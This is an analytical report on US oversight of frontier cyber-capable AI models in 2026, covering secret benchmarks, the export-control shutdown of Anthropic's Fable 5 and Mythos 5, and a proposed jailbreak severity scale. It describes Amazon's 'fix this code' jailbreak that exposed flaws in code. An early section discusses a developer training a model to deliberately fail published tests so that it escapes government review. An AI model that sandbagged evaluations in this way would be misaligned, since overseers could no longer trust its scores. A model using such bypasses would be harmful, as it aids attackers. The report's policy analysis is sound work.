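Moussouris and others also objected to the Treasury's leading role. Researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team for years, but few know the Treasury. Large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos, do know it, but they also have a reason to hesitate. The Treasury had promised to keep their scan results private and away from regulators, and American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* describes how awkwardly that promise fits with a programme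 for sharing findings across government. Companies also rely on a 2015 law that protects them from liability when they share information about threats. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, warned that the law would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

Moussouris wanted the Treasury to record a baseline immediately so that people could later judge whether Gold Eagle had helped. Officials could also use the same records to see how many of each developer's reported flaws were real.

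### The case for a secret test

Keeping the benchmark secret helps prevent cheating on the test, but publishing the framework's rules on how long a review lasts or how officials choose partners would not help anyone cheat. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) wants the government to publish those rules. She also proposes that a developer be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power, and that the developer get written reasons and a right of appeal. A private framework is easier to revise and may encourage companies to speak freely, but neither advantage seems large enough to justify hiding the basic rules from everyone else.

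The benchmark is different because a developer could train a model on published tasks. Companies usually do this to raise their scores, but here some would want to lower them. The developer of a covered model may wait a month and give officials a say in who gets it first. A developer could avoid both by training Heron to fail the published tasks while leaving its other hacking skills intact. The score could also become unreliable by accident if solutions spread online and end up in training data.

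Whether publishing a test would help attackers depends on its tasks. Attackers learn little from ExploitBench, because all its vulnerabilities have patches. A classified test might use unpatched vulnerabilities, copies of real networks or techniques that the NSA learned through spying. Publishing those would be reckless, and being able to use them is probably the best reason to give the test to the NSA.

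But outside scientists cannot correct a test without seeing it. Readers can question CAISI's margins of error for GLM-5.2 only because CAISI published the number of flaws, flags and runs. A similar mistake in the classified benchmark could go unnoticed for years, and it could decide the outcome for a model as close to the threshold as Heron. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* quotes a critic who points out that most staff at the companies have no security clearance, so few people there could catch the mistake either.

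Developers also cannot predict whether a model will be covered, which makes releases hard to plan. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they have limited ability to challenge a designation. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. If the director designated an Anthropic model but not a similar one from OpenAI, Anthropic could not show that the decision was unfair, and the NSA would struggle to justify it to the public.

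### Publishing the method and hiding the tasks

De Mooy points to export controls as a precedent for a compromise. For decades the government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, while a threshold of "60% on the NSA's test" is meaningless to someone who does not know how hard the test is. The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to measure, and some laws use it as a threshold, but later training can greatly improve a model's hacking while adding little to that amount.

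The NSA would therefore have to publish more than a number. It could describe the kinds of task, how many there are, the limits on attempts and computing, and the rule for scores close to the threshold. It could also release sample tasks as difficult as the secret ones. AISI already publishes much of this about its own tests.

This would deal with most of the cheating. A developer could still train Heron to fail the sample tasks, but testers could detect this by comparing its scores on the sample and secret tasks. Suppose Heron solves 55 of 100 sample tasks and 80 of 100 secret ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.55 × 0.45/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 6.4 percentage points. The 25-point gap is nearly four times that, far too large to attribute to chance. A model that had learned to fail every task of a certain kind would be harder to catch, because it would do badly on both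 sets.

A general description with samples would help developers a good deal, and it would help attackers little as long as the samples contained no secret techniques or unrepaired flaws. A developer whose model solved 85% of the samples could plan for a review, and one whose model solved 20% could probably plan without it. A developer whose model solved about 60% could not be sure whether to expect a review.

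Outside scientists could then criticise the design and the statistics, but they could not find faults in the secret tasks, such as a wrong answer or a broken simulated network. The NSA could let a few independent scientists with clearances examine those tasks, and could publish old ones once they were safe to reveal. Replacing published tasks would cost money because good ones are hard to make, and AISI had only eight at expert level in its main set. The expense would still be small for a test that can affect the release of the most capable models.

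The compromise would answer most of the objections to a secret benchmark while keeping its main advantages. But under the definition Axios reported, a covered model must also pose "national security risks". Unless the government explains what that means, a developer could predict its model's score exactly and still not know whether the model would be covered.

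## The June 2026 export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump offered developers a voluntary testing process, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use. The government withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them.

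Officials explained the decision mostly through anonymous remarks to reporters. Anthropic published its own account, but unnamed people also spoke on its behalf. The two sides broadly agree on the timeline but disagree about how serious the problem was and whether Anthropic refused to deal with it.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic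 warned that narrower ones were likely to exist.

Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the release. Anthropic said it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told the government about its plans several times and heard no objection. Unnamed officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the new executive order, though agencies had barely begun to design the process the company was supposed to follow. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic had not briefed the government at all, which is hard to believe because CAISI had tested the model.

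Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 soon after its release, found a way around some of its safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing two people familiar with Amazon, reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. But an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so the warning may have been less accidental than this account suggests. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening or the next morning.

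The timetable for Friday 12 June comes partly from Anthropic's statement and partly from unnamed people who spoke to Axios, some of them for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

| Time in Washington | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Unnamed official |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" | Unnamed Anthropic source |
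| Before the letter | On Trump's instructions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tells Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that export controls are coming | Unnamed US official |
| 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| Evening | Amodei calls back, and Lutnick confirms that he wants the models offline | Unnamed US official |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios |

Anthropic's side maintained that the government had never mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. This claim is consistent with hours of earlier talks, since officials could have spent the morning discussing the jailbreak without calling it a national security threat.

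David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the fullest account by a named official in a post on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so he may not have witnessed the refusal himself. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Neither side disputes that Amodei argued the bypass was minor, and Anthropic left the models online until the letter came.

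### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's report and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source programs with publicly known flaws and on new programs in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

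Repairing a program can reveal its flaws. If someone asks Fable to fix the water companies' meter program, the model adds a length check, and anyone who compares the two versions can see that the old one lacked it. An attacker could make the same request, so safeguards that block searches for flaws but allow repairs leave a gap. Closing that gap completely would stop the model from doing some of the work defenders most want from it.

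On 12 June, Anthropic described the results as a small number of minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June, it reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable had, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. Every model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

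The omission was unfortunate because the demonstration seems to be what worried officials most. In the Axios article *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the White House appeared alarmed by Fable's ability to produce such "proofs of concept". Attackers can use them as blueprints, but security teams also use them to understand a flaw and check that a fix works.

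Anthropic was right to ask how much uplift the jailbreak gave, and its comparison showed almost none for the flaws in Amazon's report. But those flaws may have been easy to find, and the known ones may have been in the models' training data. The comparison doesn't show what Fable would produce in response to the same request on harder code, where Mythos-class models have their advantage.

Suppose testers tried the request on 50 programs with difficult, unpublished flaws. If Fable exposed the flaws in 20 programs and the best freely available model exposed them in 18, the jailbreak would hardly matter. If the figures were 20 and 4, it would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Judging by Moussouris's description, Amazon's researchers did not run this test, and Anthropic's published comparison did not include it either. CAISI, which already had access to the model, was well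 placed to run it.

### Moussouris and the open letter

Anthropic asked Moussouris for her opinion of Amazon's report but was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quoted. She concluded that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests and that the model had responded as it should. In her view, Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making Fable worse at repairing software.

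Her review is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers did, because she had read their report and described their method in detail. It is weaker evidence of what Fable could do with the same technique on other code, because she did not describe running any tests herself. Stamos said he had also reviewed the research. According to TechSpot, he found some of it valid but saw "no unique capabilities" that could justify such a reaction.

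Stamos also organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of Sunday 14 June, Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 signatures the next morning, and there were nearly 150 when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories, who included security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that the order had taken the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind, and that other models could do what Amazon had shown.

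Moussouris acknowledged that many of the signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of whether its findings were serious. They were better able to judge what other models could do, because many of them used those models every day to look for flaws.

The signatories overstated their case when they claimed that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks" (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). The published tests had shown that Mythos Preview was far better than other models at building exploits, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories had a stronger argument about what people could do with Fable, whose safeguards still blocked most such work. Stamos pointed out that a user could not simply give Fable the whole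 Linux kernel and ask it to find every security bug.

### The government's case

The administration judged Fable by its underlying model. An unnamed official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. By that standard, it did not matter that Amazon's researchers had used easy examples. In April, Anthropic had called such a model's capabilities too dangerous for general release. In June, it had relied on safeguards to make a similar model fit for public release, but a change of wording had bypassed them.

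Sacks made a version of this argument. He said that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people use such a weapon could hardly be minor. The argument is stronger for a universal jailbreak than for a narrow one, which unlocks only part of what the model can do. Anthropic called this jailbreak narrow and the White House called it serious, but they had no agreed scale for judging how much a jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

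The administration was also worried about China. Some weeks before the order, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told them that about 50 more had access, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. The White House said one recipient had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The company denied any link with China. An unnamed source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off the company's access when asked.

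The Post also reported that the NSA was urging emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable. Gizmodo noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. The report suited Amazon because it made the company's call look less decisive, but that does not make the report wrong.

A second report about China has much weaker support. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos or used the jailbreak, but they did not explain the basis for the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

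Amazon's report does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, but concern about China does. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them. Restricting both models made more sense if officials no longer trusted Anthropic to choose its partners. Amazon's finding may therefore have triggered a decision that the NSA already wanted for other reasons.

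A source told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns about the models, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). If five companies had each tested Fable and found similar gaps, officials would have had good reason to worry. But the other executives' calls added almost nothing if they had only heard about Amazon's finding, for the reason Goldman gives. It is unclear from the public accounts which of these happened.

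Finally, officials thought Anthropic was dismissive. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access. Its attitude was relevant up to a point, since a company that brushes aside a small jailbreak might also be slow to deal with a large one. But officials could not use Amodei's manner to judge how dangerous this jailbreak was, and Anthropic had a reasonable technical argument that it was not very dangerous.

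The government may have had better evidence than it disclosed. A White House spokesperson told The Atlantic that the jailbreak "was very serious" but that the details were classified (*The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*). A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it realized the issue needed attention, but did not make clear whether it ran them before Lutnick sent the letter. No agency has published a pre-order comparison with other models.

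### The reported NSA test

Some commentators attributed the order to a more alarming result. On 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. TechSpot described the remark as the most cited explanation for how quickly the government acted.

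An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems through Project Glasswing. The model identified some vulnerabilities within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner's remark in The Economist, also warned against taking it literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

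There is no good evidence that this test triggered the order. Neither Sacks nor the officials who explained the decision to Axios cited it. The test covered what Mythos could do for authorised testers, so it could not have shown whether strangers could get past Fable's safeguards. But it probably made the NSA more worried about wide access to the model. The agency had reportedly already been pressing for controls, and it later helped judge Anthropic's repairs.

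### Interested messengers and a distrusted reviewer

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it in AI. Its investment gave it good reason not to embarrass a company that had just filed to go public, which makes its warning more credible, but as a competitor it stood to gain if Fable disappeared. Officials could not weigh these interests against each other, but they could have checked the finding without deciding how far to trust Amazon.

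Part of Jassy's message also seems to have been lost. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, but the order covered only Anthropic's. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted that Bessent did not oversee AI testing, though banks and other companies trusted him. The warning passed from Amazon's researchers to its chief executive, then to the Treasury secretary. Officials then decided to cut off access, and Trump soon approved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. All this took about a day, and CAISI had no obvious part in it.

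When Anthropic brought in Moussouris, the administration distrusted her too. A source told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". Praise for her analysis from Chris Krebs, whom Trump had fired as head of the government's cybersecurity agency in 2020, did not help. Yet Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She also helped create the Pentagon's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws, and spent years negotiating changes to international export rules that had accidentally covered defensive security work.

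Anthropic had chosen the reviewer, which gave officials a better reason for caution than her supposed politics did. Her politics were no guide to whether Fable had done anything that Opus 4.8 could not. The remedy was to give Amazon's report to a second reviewer chosen by the government. CAISI could have done the work within days, and its staff could have checked her claims by rerunning the tests.

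Because the government published no reasons, outsiders also had to guess at its motives. Nolan reported that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, but Sacks insisted that the dispute had nothing to do with the order. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government.

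### The legal basis

Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the Commerce Department's export controls. The department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Four House members, two from each party, understood Lutnick's letter to be one of these. Their letter to him, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), cites a rule meant to keep technology away from foreign military intelligence.

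Reuters' account of the order, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), supports that reading. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But according to a Bloomberg report, published in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he gave no facts to explain why the restrictions were necessary. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

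The order applied inside the United States because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, known as a "deemed export", even when that person is in the country. Anthropic would have needed a licence to provide the models to a Canadian customer, whether in Toronto or Chicago, or to a Canadian engineer on its own staff. It could identify its own engineers but not the nationality of its customers, so the order led to a shutdown for Americans as well.

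Is-informed letters usually concern narrower dealings, such as a shipment of chips to a suspect customer in China. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. Those who lost access included AISI, which was evaluating the models at the time, and hospitals and companies in Britain. Anthropic already barred people in China from using its products. The order may have stopped some who had evaded that ban, but most of those it cut off had no connection to military intelligence.

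Critics raised three main legal objections, one of which concerned remote access. Export control specialists told Reuters that people normally use AI models remotely. A user's question travels to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, while the model stays where it is. The existing regulations do not control such access, so it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything that Lutnick had power to restrict. A foreign spy agency can benefit from using a model without obtaining a copy, which is a good argument for changing the rules but does not show that they already cover remote use.

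Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, questioned whether the order could survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts had treated published computer code as protected speech. He told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

Lutnick had also relied on the law's provisions for emerging technologies, which an expert told Reuters the Commerce Department had never used before. The House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as those provisions require. They also asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, and whether the department had evaluated other models against the same standard. Officials would need the same answers to apply the decision to the next model.

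Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks, so the dispute did little to settle these questions. Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a law giving the government power to block unsafe releases, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

### How the two sides settled

Anthropic's senior technical staff arrived in Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan wrote that the government was reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. The talks stalled the next day. On Friday 19 June Trump told Axios that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat: "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." The controls remained in force for another 11 days.

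According to a US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic came to Washington wanting to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, and the company made more. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with a technical background, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. The agency heads then approved the changes one after another.

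The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands. He kept the controls for everyone else and did not mention Fable. The less restricted model therefore came back first, for users the government had approved. This again suggests that officials cared at least as much about who had access as about the jailbreak.

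On 30 June the government lifted the remaining export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 still depended on talks with the government about further partners. Anthropic also promised more early access for government testers and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

The main technical change was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to this technique, not to jailbreaks in general. If the classifier missed exactly 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Anthropic monitors use of the model partly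 to catch people who keep trying.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine programming and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the rate of these false alarms, but even a low rate can affect many people, because far more users want to fix their own code than attack someone else's. Suppose Fable receives a million coding requests in a day, and 100 of them come from attackers using Amazon's technique. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would block 99 attack requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Moussouris criticized the result in the title of a later post, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

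Anthropic limited the disruption by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so most of those 5,000 programmers would still get help from a weaker model, but attackers might too. Anthropic had already found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws as Fable in Amazon's examples, so the new classifier gave little protection for flaws that easy to find. The classifier is useful because it denies attackers Fable's help with flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, but neither side published evidence that Amazon's technique had ever exposed such a flaw.

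Moussouris had said that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the specific technique, so the first claim was too strong, but the extra false alarms support the second.

Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published those tests. It could have held this view and still rejected Anthropic's first repairs, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a particular gap. But if CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, its judgement would have been useful before the government withdrew the model.

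### The hold on GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had approved, Axios reported on 25 June. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day, a few hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

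OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's situation. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government then asked for the limit. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company still objected to making the arrangement permanent, saying it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them.

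CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had approval for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. This accurately described the executive order, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline.

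The hold on GPT-5.6 did less harm than the order against Anthropic. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 but did not lose a tool it was already using. Fable's users had the model for three days, then lost it for nearly three weeks while Anthropic and the government worked out what Amazon's finding meant. With the hold, the government also did not need to stretch the export laws or cut off AISI, and CAISI could finish its extra tests before the public release.

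## A proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The June dispute between Anthropic and the White House was partly about whether Amazon's bypass counted as a "jailbreak". In three phone calls, Dario Amodei told officials that it was not really one, because it did not let people use Fable 5 without its guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Officials considered it a serious jailbreak. By 18 June the two sides were working together on a way to rate such flaws and guide government intervention, unnamed officials said in Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026).

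At the beginning of July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic hopes developers and governments will use the scale to discuss jailbreaks in the same terms.

### How the scoring works

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

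| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available | Existing tools do the same | Work at an expert's level, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many unrelated ones |
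| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that takes a prompting expert a week to reproduce might still yield an exploit that few security experts could write. The capability gain is lower if most of the model's output is wrong and only a security expert can pick out the correct parts, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

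The rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Raters can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique rarely works. They might also raise it because the developer cannot quickly block the jailbreak, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other known ones. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's sample ratings. A public prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

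Because the scores are added, a modest gain that anyone can look up and use may rate as high as a large gain known only to its discoverer. That is defensible, since attackers can use the modest gain today. But adding the scores also makes the difference between no gain and a slight gain very important, because the other three axes are ignored when there is no gain but count in full once there is even a slight one.

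### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. Log4j treated certain text in those records as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could type such text into a login form and make the server download and run their code.

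In two of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and it finds Log4Shell when no other tool can, so the jailbreak is severe. In a third, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain over existing tools is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The baseline for building exploits moved almost as quickly in 2026. In the spring, Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model on ExploitBench. By September, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, had built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The difference between their success rates, 12.2% and 13.7%, could easily be due to chance.

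If a jailbreak in June had made Fable build exploits as well as Mythos could, its capability gain would have been high. By September, the same jailbreak would have had little or no capability gain on this kind of task, even though attackers had better tools than in June. A low CJS level therefore means that blocking the jailbreak would not deprive attackers of much, though they may still be dangerous.

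### Scoring Amazon's finding twice

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to reveal flaws by asking it to repair code. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same flaws and found that they could match Fable's results. The table scores the technique twice, first assuming that weaker models would also match Fable on other code, and then assuming that Fable would reveal flaws in harder code that no other available model could find. The scores in the last column are estimates.

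| Axis | If weaker models can match it | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, so scoring stops | High |
| Breadth | Not scored | Middling: it worked on several programs, but only to expose flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Middling: the request was simple, but the researchers turned the output into test scripts by hand |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero or full, depending on the date and the reading |
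| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-2 or CJS-3 |

Anthropic's guidance supported two different discoverability scores for Amazon's technique on 11 June. It gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, but zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon had not published the technique, but the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code", as Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* noted. Within days the press had printed the phrase, so the full score applied.

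The choice of baseline has a much larger effect. It moves the same finding from the bottom of the scale to the middle or higher, though everyone may agree on what Amazon's researchers did. Even a slight capability gain would have brought the other three axes into the total.

Anthropic's tests support a rating of CJS-0 for the flaws in Amazon's report, and Techzine, which was critical of Anthropic, also considered the jailbreak "minor" at most. But a rating is supposed to cover the technique, which an attacker could try on other code, and nobody has published a comparison on harder programs.

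If both sides had used the scale in June, they would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, and officials could have asked CAISI to measure it. They would still have argued, but about something more useful than whether to call the bypass a jailbreak.

### Who chooses the baseline

Developers knew about this difficulty before Fable existed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the "baselining challenge" an open question and suggested that companies might agree on common practices. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10 under an older system, *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The system's test for anthrax, for example, checks how much of the necessary technical content appears in the model's answer. The formula doesn't account for what an attacker could find elsewhere. This makes it easier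 to apply, but an official may not be able to tell from a high score whether the jailbreak has helped anyone.

Anthropic's baseline is whatever attackers can already use, including scanners, public collections of exploits and "comparable publicly deployed resources". A rater still has to decide what belongs on that list. GPT-5.5 is publicly available, but its safeguards block some requests. If the rater compares Fable with GPT-5.5 without its safeguards, the baseline includes help that most attackers cannot get.

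It is harder to decide whether the baseline should include other companies' jailbroken models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably break the safeguards of four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. An attacker with $300 can therefore use Grok 4.5's capabilities. If raters include those capabilities in the baseline, one company's weak safeguards will lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models, but leaving them out will exaggerate what attackers gain from jailbreaking Fable 5.

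The cost of running an open model also affects how much a jailbreak helps. GLM-5.3 is free to download, and Anthropic cut the model's refusal rate to 6% by altering it, but running it at a useful speed takes a great deal of computing power, which a foreign intelligence service has and a teenager probably doesn't. The same jailbreak may therefore help the teenager a lot and the intelligence service not at all.

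Raters also need to judge the comparison models by the same standard as the jailbroken one. If Fable finds a flaw on the first attempt, and a cheaper model finds it once in 200 attempts among many false alarms, the cheaper model has not matched Fable. Fort's smaller models, for example, raised false alarms on repaired code, and a rater who counted such alarms as matches would underestimate the capability gain.

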